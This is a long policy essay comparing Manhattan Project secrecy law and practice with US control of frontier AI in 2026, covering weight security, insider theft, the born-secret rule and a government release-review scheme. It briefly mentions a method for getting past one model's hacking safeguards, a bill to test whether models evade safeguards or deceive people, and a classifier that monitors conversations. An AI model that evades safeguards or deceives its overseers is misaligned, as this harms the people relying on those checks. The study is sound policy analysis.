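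RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and running a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth security level would require new research and help from national security agencies. On this scale, the Soviet effort against the Manhattan Project was a fifth-level operation.

The levels concern the theft of weights, so they only partly measure compartmentalization. Fuchs took knowledge, and a researcher could likewise memorize a laboratory's algorithmic secrets and leave with them, even if its weights were perfectly secure.

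### From Aschenbrenner's charge to 2026

In 2024, Aschenbrenner complained partly about this second kind of loss. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal divisions, and that researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. He had inside knowledge from working at OpenAI, but he also had a grievance because the company had dismissed him.

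In April 2025 Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which drew on conversations with laboratory staff and former intelligence and special forces personnel. They found the laboratories' security badly inadequate against China. They also said more than Aschenbrenner had about the danger that a cheap physical attack could put a data centre costing billions of dollars out of action for months. Finally, they asked who would oversee a secret government project, a question Groves had avoided until 1944.

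Laboratories were already tightening their rules. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The standard was aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It is close to RAND's third level, except that it does not cover the most capable insiders, including people in Fuchs's position.

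Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends a target level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire, but does not claim that the company has met those targets. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires stronger security for models with high-risk abilities but does not grade it on RAND's scale. None of these three documents promises to stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

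OpenAI came closest to Groves's system in its treatment of staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had adopted "information tenting", under which only approved employees could learn about certain projects. While it was developing the model later called o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on offline computers and controlled entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans. Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted internal access to their encryption findings.

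Known thefts have mostly involved insiders and trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with companies in China. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China. In August 2025 xAI sued another engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. Like the wartime spies, Ding had legitimate access, but his motive was apparently commercial, which gives investigators more to look for than Hall's beliefs did.

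### What Manhattan-level practice would require

A laboratory that followed Groves's example would have the government investigate every employee who handled model weights or training methods, and would exclude or closely watch anyone it doubted. This would make it harder to hire and keep researchers in a field that recruits from all over the world, including China. Groves cleared Oppenheimer despite investigators' doubts because the project needed him, and a laboratory might keep a brilliant researcher for much the same reason.

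The most sensitive work would move to isolated sites with guarded entrances, monitored communications and no direct connection to the internet. Unlike the Army, which did not have to sell its plutonium, AI companies earn their money by running models for customers in many data centres, and they have to guard every copy of the weights.

A compartmentalized laboratory would also divide knowledge among its teams. One team might prepare data without knowing the training method, while another tested a model without knowing how it was built. OpenAI's tents are a modest version of this. Judging by Los Alamos, a laboratory could let a small group of researchers talk freely behind a secure perimeter, but it would have to trust everyone in the group. Dividing knowledge more finely could keep safety researchers from seeing a problem that spans several teams.

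Under the Manhattan Project's rules, AI researchers could not move freely between rival companies, and current practice differs most from the project on this point. A wartime physicist needed permission even to visit another laboratory on the same project. In 2025 Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI, reportedly with offers worth up to $100 million, and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Researchers who move this way know which experiments worked and which failed, even if they take no files. California, where most of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a laboratory there could not impose Groves's rule by contract.

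## What is the born-secret rule, and could it cover AI?

The born-secret rule is a reading of the Atomic Energy Act under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. It might already apply to an AI model that generates instructions for building a nuclear weapon, although no court has ruled on this. It does not cover research on AI itself. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but a broad one would probably fail in court unless the government could show that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

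### From the Smyth Report to a statute

During the war, nuclear secrecy mostly bound people who had joined the project. They had promised to keep quiet, and the government could prosecute them under the Espionage Act of 1917 if they gave secrets away. The voluntary censorship of the press ended with the war.

The government released the Smyth Report three days after it bombed Nagasaki. Besides satisfying public curiosity, the report showed the project's scientists what they could now safely discuss. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, notes that the report barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. It described only the most obvious way to set off a bomb, firing one piece of material into another. A Federation of American Scientists review of his later book quotes his remark that "disclosure could be a form of control as well".

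This line meant little to scientists who had never joined the project. In the autumn of 1945, nine young physicists and chemists at the University of Pennsylvania, led by William Stephens, tried to work out how the bomb functioned. They had spent the war on radar and had no access to nuclear secrets. Using the Smyth Report and published papers, they gave each other seminars and turned their notes into a book. One chapter mentioned that a bomb could squeeze its core by "a spherically symmetrical implosion". This was the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, and even the word "implosion" was secret.

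Their publisher grew nervous, and the group agreed to let the War Department see the manuscript. It was the first privately written work that the Manhattan Project's new Declassification Office had considered. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, saw that the office could not ask for precise cuts without revealing which guesses were right, so he advised it to say nothing. Instead, its director went to Philadelphia and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, and Stephens replied that "implosion" was in the dictionary.

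Groves insisted that the authors remove the section on bomb design, and they gave in. The book came out in late 1948 and attracted almost no attention. The episode showed that outsiders could deduce an important secret and that the government could suppress the result without clear legal power to do so.

Congress had to decide what power the government should have over atomic secrets. The War Department backed a bill that would have let a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) write its own secrecy rules. Many scientists lobbied against it, arguing that the Soviets could rediscover anything Americans hid and that secrecy would slow American research. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill of December 1945 left basic science open and relied on the Espionage Act to protect particular applications.

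McMahon's bill became much stricter in committee. According to Wellerstein's *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022), Groves leaked news of a small Soviet spy ring in Canada, which set off the first public alarm about atomic spies. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on Wellerstein's blog, dates the new secrecy clause to April. Legislators also could not find a workable line between basic science and technical information, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, so the final Act controlled both. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

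### What "all data" means

The Act called the information it controlled Restricted Data. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but changed the definition only slightly:

| Part of the definition | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | All data on their "manufacture or utilization" | Adds their "design" |
| Material | Producing "fissionable material" | Producing "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium |
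| Energy | Using the material to produce "power" | Using it to produce "energy" |
| Exceptions | Data the AEC finds it can release "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | Data the AEC has declassified because release poses no "undue risk" |

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* still gives the 1954 definition.

A government document usually becomes secret when an official finds that it fits a category set by presidential order and marks it secret. These orders cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act, any information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, without an official's decision. The AEC could release information from the category but could not add new subjects to it. McMahon defended this as a limit on the commission, which "can only reduce" the scope of the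 crime.

The rule has odd results when the information comes from a private person. If a chemist with no government connection finds a better way to enrich uranium, the Act does not forbid the discovery, but it forbids the chemist from telling anyone who lacks authority to know. Quist points out that the chemist might not even be allowed to keep the notes without a security clearance. Since 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has been able to decide that private work is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first used this procedure in June 2001, for information about enriching uranium with lasers.

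It is unclear whether Congress meant the law to reach so far. Wellerstein says Congress made the clause broad on purpose, to cover the whole subject and let the AEC only narrow it. But during the war officials had assumed that nuclear secrecy applied only to what government employees produced, and the Act did not specify whether "all data" went further. In a passage quoted in Harris's *How nuclear information has been hidden* (2021), Wellerstein says only that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that nuclear weapons information is born secret. He told D'Agostino (2021) that about three people probably drafted and checked the clause. Some readers already took it to cover private work in 1946, and the government gradually adopted that reading. Later officials may therefore have shaped the born-secret rule as much as the people who wrote the Act did.

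The penalties were severe and, until 1969, included death, but the government mostly used the law to persuade people. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to remove parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, four companies agreed to the AEC's request to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Because everyone complied, no court had to decide whether the AEC could have forced them.

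### How industry loosened the rule in 1954

The 1946 Act gave private companies almost no access to Restricted Data except for defence work. This was tolerable while the government owned the whole industry, but by the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries through an initiative he called Atoms for Peace.

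The 1954 Act kept the born-secret rule but made information easier to release. Under the old test, the AEC could release information only if doing so would not harm national security. The new test of "undue risk" let it accept a small danger in return for a benefit. The Act also required the AEC to review its secrets continuously, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for releasing them. In 1955 the AEC began to issue permits that let companies use Restricted Data in civilian work, and it created a lower-level clearance for people who needed only less sensitive material.

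The United States accepted a risk in making this change. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping another country build reactors would help it build bombs. Quist writes that the new law relied on safeguards to prevent this, although people generally accepted that a country with reactors would gain the ability to make weapons. Congress had already relaxed the 1946 rules in 1951 to allow some sharing with other countries, and the AEC began letting companies join study teams the same year. The government loosened the secrecy partly because businesses had a use for the information. A similar law for AI would face this pressure from the start, because AI companies already sell their products to the public.

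### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

The only court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. Such a bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite fusion fuel, and the method was still secret. Morland had no clearance and said he had used only unclassified sources. He had also interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees.

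The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin for an order blocking the article's publication. Courts call such an order a prior restraint and presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test associated with that case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation.

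According to Zhang and Henderson in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government conceded that much of Morland's information was public, but argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. If a court accepts this argument, an author can break the law by combining facts that anyone is free to read separately.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March, then a preliminary injunction on 26 March to last while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage the right to free speech, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also thought the case differed from the Pentagon Papers because a specific statute,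 the Atomic Energy Act, prohibited the disclosure.

In his comparison, Warren gave great weight to how bad the outcome would be and little to how likely the article was to cause it. A country that read the article would still have needed a working fission bomb, fusion fuel and a large weapons programme. Wellerstein makes a similar point about the appeal, where the government struggled to connect drawings of general concepts to any particular future harm. Warren's reasoning could be used to justify suppressing almost any research that could conceivably lead to catastrophe, including much research on AI.

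The injunction also drew attention to what it was meant to hide. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing the public sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government accidentally released more secrets during the case. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the design in a letter to another senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper published his letter.

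The government dropped the case as moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide. The appeals court cancelled the injunction, and the article appeared in November. Wellerstein writes that the appeals judges had been leaning towards finding the born-secret rule possibly unconstitutional. The First Amendment Encyclopedia still treats Warren's opinion as a precedent, but it is a weak one because it came from a trial court and the injunction was later cancelled.

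### Cryptographers and the NSA

At about the same time, the NSA tried to gain similar control over cryptography. University researchers had begun to publish encryption methods that governments might not be able to break. U.S. law lets the government order inventors not to disclose what they try to patent. In 1978 the government used this law to order George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep a patent application for an encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after he protested. In December 1980 a congressional report found that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate or whether the law violated the First Amendment.

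Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. A group of academics and officials considered the problem, and in 1981 most of them instead recommended a voluntary system, in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication but could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even a voluntary system.

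This was much closer to Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 than to the Act of 1946, but it was weaker than the committee because Breit had the cooperation of the editors who decided what to print. Congress did not extend the born-secret rule to cryptography, even though cryptography was plainly important to national security and the agency that wanted control was powerful. Cryptography had produced no event like Hiroshima, and businesses increasingly needed encryption to protect their data. AI has produced no such event either, and businesses increasingly need it too, though its commercial value is much larger.

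### Would a model that explains a bomb break the law?

The Atomic Energy Act, as written, could apply to AI if a model produced Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think this is quite possible. A language model can gather scattered facts and combine them into something new, which is what the government said Morland had done. It wouldn't matter that the model had learned only from public sources.

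They argue that the Energy Secretary could demand information from the developer, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Act. The court could then block a company from releasing a model. A criminal case would be harder, because prosecutors would have to show that someone intended to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to injure it.

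Warren seemed to think that the danger of the information was enough to show such a reason. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court might say the same of a developer, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. Perversely, a company that tested its models and published its worries would then face more legal risk than one that said nothing. A developer could answer that it took precautions because it did not want anyone to misuse the model. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data. That seems too confident, because the only decision in their favour concerned a human author, and an appeals court cancelled the injunction.

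The legal position also depends on how the company releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter answers, so perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be secret. If it publishes the weights and anyone can extract bomb designs from them, the weights might be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think the weights might even become Restricted Data during training, when the model first encodes the information. In that case, a company could own weights worth billions of dollars that it could not legally show to most of its staff.

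A developer cannot easily find out whether it has this problem. Most of its employees lack nuclear clearances, so they cannot tell a correct design from a plausible wrong one. A government expert who told them which answers were correct would reveal the secret. Bradbury faced the same difficulty with the Philadelphia manuscript.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, found a partial solution. They began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. The NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency could share with people who had no access to the secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. In August 2025, the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. It can block a suspicious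 conversation without anyone telling Anthropic whether the model's answer was right.

This cooperation is voluntary. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations with officials will be enough once smaller developers reach the same level, and they want the government to publish clear thresholds and a testing procedure. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would create part of such a procedure. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced it on 27 July 2026.

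The bill would have the national laboratories test whether advanced models can reveal nuclear secrets, get around safeguards or deceive people. According to the sponsors' statement, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), it would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years and would require them to give the testers secure access. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year, and the programme would last seven years.

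According to the Deseret News, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes losing control of nuclear weapons and generating Restricted Data. So the bill adopts the old legal category of Restricted Data, but it would mainly produce tests and advice. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later.

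Caprio also argued that testing the largest models would in effect cover smaller ones, because many smaller models are trained on the large models' answers. But a small developer could train its model on different data, remove its safeguards and publish the weights. The bill would miss some of the releases that worry Zhang and Henderson most.

The ATOMIC Act treats AI as something that might leak nuclear secrets. A legislator could support it without believing that AI is a superweapon. Treating AI as Congress treated fission in 1946 would mean making knowledge of how to build AI models secret.

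### Could Congress make AI research born secret?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines this possibility in detail. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. They consider secrecy for AI research a sound policy, so their doubts about whether it would survive in court deserve attention.

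They conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify private AI research. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a question of great economic or political importance, and the Court no longer defers to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The Defense Production Act, which presidents have used to direct industry in emergencies, would be a poor substitute because it is meant to secure supplies of useful things. Congress would have to pass a new statute to give an agency the authority to classify this research.

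The statute would then have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect algorithms but not weights. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged rules that required a government licence to export his encryption program. The courts treated source code, which programmers write and read, as speech, but did not extend that reasoning to object code, the version a machine runs. The rulings never became binding nationally.

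Training algorithms resemble source code because researchers write them in readable programming languages, discuss them at conferences and teach them to students. Weights are billions or trillions of numbers that no one reads as an argument, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code. A company might reply that a language model's whole function is to express things, which makes its weights hard to separate from its speech. Mark and Scher take this objection seriously but find the comparison with object code more convincing.

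If they are right, a born-secret law would be weakest where it most resembled the Act of 1946. The Act restricted ideas, and in AI the ideas are the algorithms, which have the best claim to protection. The government could restrict weights more easily, but it would not need a born-secret rule to do so, because it could require companies to get a licence before releasing or exporting them.

The courts treat a licence differently from a ban on publishing research. Mark and Scher call a licensing scheme an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal, and if the government has to justify a refusal. Using a born-secret law to stop a paper would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case, and a statute declaring the information secret would not be enough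 to meet it.

The government could point to two cities destroyed by nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The encryption attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026 might come closer to meeting the test if publication would let people break systems in use. But a court could forbid publication of one such attack without accepting that a general method for training models was equally dangerous. A training method has many harmless uses, and any disaster would depend on what other people later built with it.

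Congress made nuclear information secret in 1946, a year after Hiroshima had shown what the weapon could do. It had passed no such law in 1940, when the danger was still theoretical. The lack of a born-secret law for AI in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the government doubts AI could be a superweapon.

One practical advantage of a born-secret law is that it would cover a new technique on the day someone invented it, provided the definition was clear enough for the inventor to know it applied. An agency that had to write a regulation for every new technique would fall behind in a fast-moving field. Mark and Scher estimate that an important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, one or two months in public comment, and up to 90 more days in a second review. That adds up to about eight months, not counting drafting, though Congress could allow shortcuts.

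### Why AI is harder to define than fissile material

Nuclear law could use physics to define what it covers. Special nuclear material consists of particular substances that an instrument can detect, and few people need to handle them. A chemist can usually tell whether an experiment concerns the production of plutonium. AI has no comparable material that a law could name. The mathematics used to train a chatbot also works for training programs that translate documents or predict the weather, and thousands of companies and universities use it.

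The ATOMIC Act defines advanced AI by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This is a workable way to choose which models to test, but it would go out of date in a secrecy law. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, a new model with that ability would fall outside the definition. The threshold also doesn't cover ideas. A researcher might discover the better method on a small model, far below the threshold, and legally publish a paper that could be more useful to a rival than the weights of any one model.

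Congress could instead define the subject by what a system can do, such as methods for building AI that improves its own successors. That definition would be closer to the danger that worries people who call AI a superweapon. However, researchers often do not know what a method will make possible until someone has tried it at scale, and an official judging the method would not know either. McMillan and Abelson had the same trouble in 1940, when they published the neptunium letter without seeing its connection to a bomb.

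Copying the phrase "all data" would avoid these gaps by covering everything about advanced AI. Such broad coverage was possible in 1946 because the government owned the nuclear industry and employed or paid most of the people in it. A similar clause for AI would classify textbooks, published code and the daily work of a large private industry. If Congress also copied McMahon's design, the responsible agency would have to spend its first months releasing most of what the law had just classified. Meanwhile, developers in other countries would keep publishing.

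Enforcement would be harder too. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that written information is rarely enough to build a nuclear weapon, because a country also needs skills and factories. He contrasted this with a computer virus, whose code is the finished technology. Model weights are much closer to the virus, while algorithmic secrets fall between the virus and the bomb. Keeping weights secret would therefore achieve more than nuclear secrecy did, but one leak would also do more damage. Mark and Scher mention Jack Teixeira, an American airman arrested in 2023 after posting secret military documents in an online chat group. The government could punish him but could not get the documents back.

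A narrower law would have a better chance. Congress could restrict the weights of the most capable models and a short list of specific methods, and let an agency add to the list, subject to quick appeal in court. Such a law would lack the automatic secrecy that made the Act of 1946 unusual, because somebody would have to identify each dangerous method before it became secret. The government would also have to know what the AI laboratories had discovered, which the AEC could take for granted when it owned the nuclear laboratories.

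## How much control does the United States government take over frontier AI?

In 2026 the United States government gained a large say in when the most capable AI models reach the public. But it does not own the laboratories that make them, choose their staff or tell them what to build, all of which it did for the bomb. Its control over releases depends mostly on requests that companies have accepted, and on an order in June that forced one company to withdraw its best models. The government keeps most of the rules secret, so outsiders can't tell how far its control goes.

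### What the government controlled in the 1940s

The Army owned the wartime plants, and private companies built and ran them under contract. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the two largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge. These companies solved many engineering problems themselves, but Groves and his staff decided what each plant would make and by when. The government was the only customer, and no one could work on the project without its clearance. In 1946 the Atomic Energy Act gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

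The United States and Britain also tried to buy up uranium ore. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust to secure it, above all from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known mine. According to Ord, the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war. A uranium-235 bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs.

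The uranium shortage seriously held back Japan and the Soviet Union. The head of the Soviet project thought that uranium found in defeated Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. But the United States and Britain could not have controlled the supply forever, because low-grade ore is common.

### The executive order of June 2026

The present policy began with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed officials in April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

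1. Agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
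4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order specifies that this section does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. In Lawfare, Frazier called the section "conspicuously hands-off", though he had earlier helped propose a similar arrangement.

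Companies had some success in bargaining over the order's terms. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), compares the order with a May draft that would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, when some industry officials wanted 14 days.

The order's test covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing weapons or building better AI would apparently not count as a covered frontier model. The order is therefore weak evidence that the government regards AI in general as a superweapon.

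### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the government intervened much more directly. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company responded by switching the models off for everyone.

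The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept users from Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the trick worked in only one narrow case, and that using it on competitors' models that faced no restrictions would produce similar help. The company said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

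Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June. It had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

The government's motive for the June order is uncertain. The government had been fighting Anthropic since February, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed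 the company's publicity, writing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

OpenAI's experience suggests that security was at least part of the motive, because OpenAI had no comparable feud with the administration. On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that Google also gave the government a model specialised for cybersecurity before releasing it that month.

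### The framework and the lawsuit

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The order classified the hacking test, and the threshold for a covered model is also secret, but the order did not say that the framework itself would be secret. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

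OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly left out of these talks. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Even the most junior wartime contractor at least knew that the Army's rules applied to it, but a small AI developer might not know that its model was close to the threshold.

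Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. It sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on 1 September. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what law allows the scheme (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, it calls the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

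Officials blacked out nearly everything in the first batch of records, which ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first page showed little except the names of two White House technology officials.

On 30 October the government said it had found 30 more records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. However, it had to supply an index describing what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index:

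- One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- Another is a draft executive order from May, which includes a discussion of legal authority. The government offered this draft in answer to the question of what law supports the scheme.
- The other 28 are emails and a letter to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

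These 28 messages are the best documentary evidence that the government is controlling access to particular models. The earliest is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework was finished. This suggests that officials were approving individual customers before they wrote the rules.

The index also makes it less clear whether the framework is classified. The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although in August the White House official had implied that it was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or only the part about thresholds may be classified. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, found no court ruling on whether the government may keep these records secret.

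### The NSA's review of unreleased models

In December VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. In his view, no other federal agency has both the skill and the staff to test the best models for dangerous hacking abilities.

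VandeHei named no sources, but his account fits the messages in the index and the order, which gives the NSA's director the decision on covered models. His claim about rejected models is harder to assess because he did not identify them or explain whether "rejected" means that a company abandoned a release, delayed it or changed the safeguards. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 might be among the "several", in which case less of the policy would be hidden than his claim suggests. It is also unclear whether the NSA gave orders or made requests, and what legal power it would have used.

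### How a voluntary scheme can work like a licence

No law requires a developer to get a licence from the NSA before releasing a model, but a developer may still find it too risky to release one without the agency's permission.

A company that shows a new model to the government before release may lose up to 30 days of sales. If it doesn't, it can start selling at once, but the Commerce Department might restrict the model without warning, as it did in June. Anthropic was offline for only 18 days, less than the full review period, but it had to cut off existing users and did not know how long the ban would last. It had also just filed confidentially to sell its shares to the public, and a ban gives investors a reason to stay away. Most companies would rather wait, so the government can review new models without ordering companies to submit them.

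The Center for American Progress makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of Trump, worries that a president could use the system to reward friends and punish enemies. Yet it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to court review.

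Its argument is persuasive about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI publicly changed its plans at the government's request and then waited for approval. Whether companies cooperate mainly out of fear is less certain. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own in April, and a developer might welcome a free test by the NSA's experts or want to share the blame if something goes wrong.

The Atomic Energy Commission relied on the same kind of cooperation when it asked companies in the 1960s to stop their centrifuge research. The AI scheme could also last for years, as long as nobody refuses to cooperate.

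A licensing law would probably need the safeguards that courts expect, such as clear standards and a right of appeal. The voluntary scheme sets a time limit on the government's access but has no publicly known appeal process, so it gives officials more freedom and companies less protection than a licensing law would.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, will help run it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

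Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a matter of national security. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice. But the force has a much broader job than a weapons programme would. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump described AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, comparisons that fit a general-purpose technology better than a superweapon.

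*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Six companies had already accepted audits in principle in the White House accord of September, so this may be another request that works because companies have agreed to it. Nothing announced so far gives Clayton anything like the budget, troops and first claim on scarce materials that Groves had.

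### Congress and the president

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Three stronger proposals were under consideration by 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

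| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
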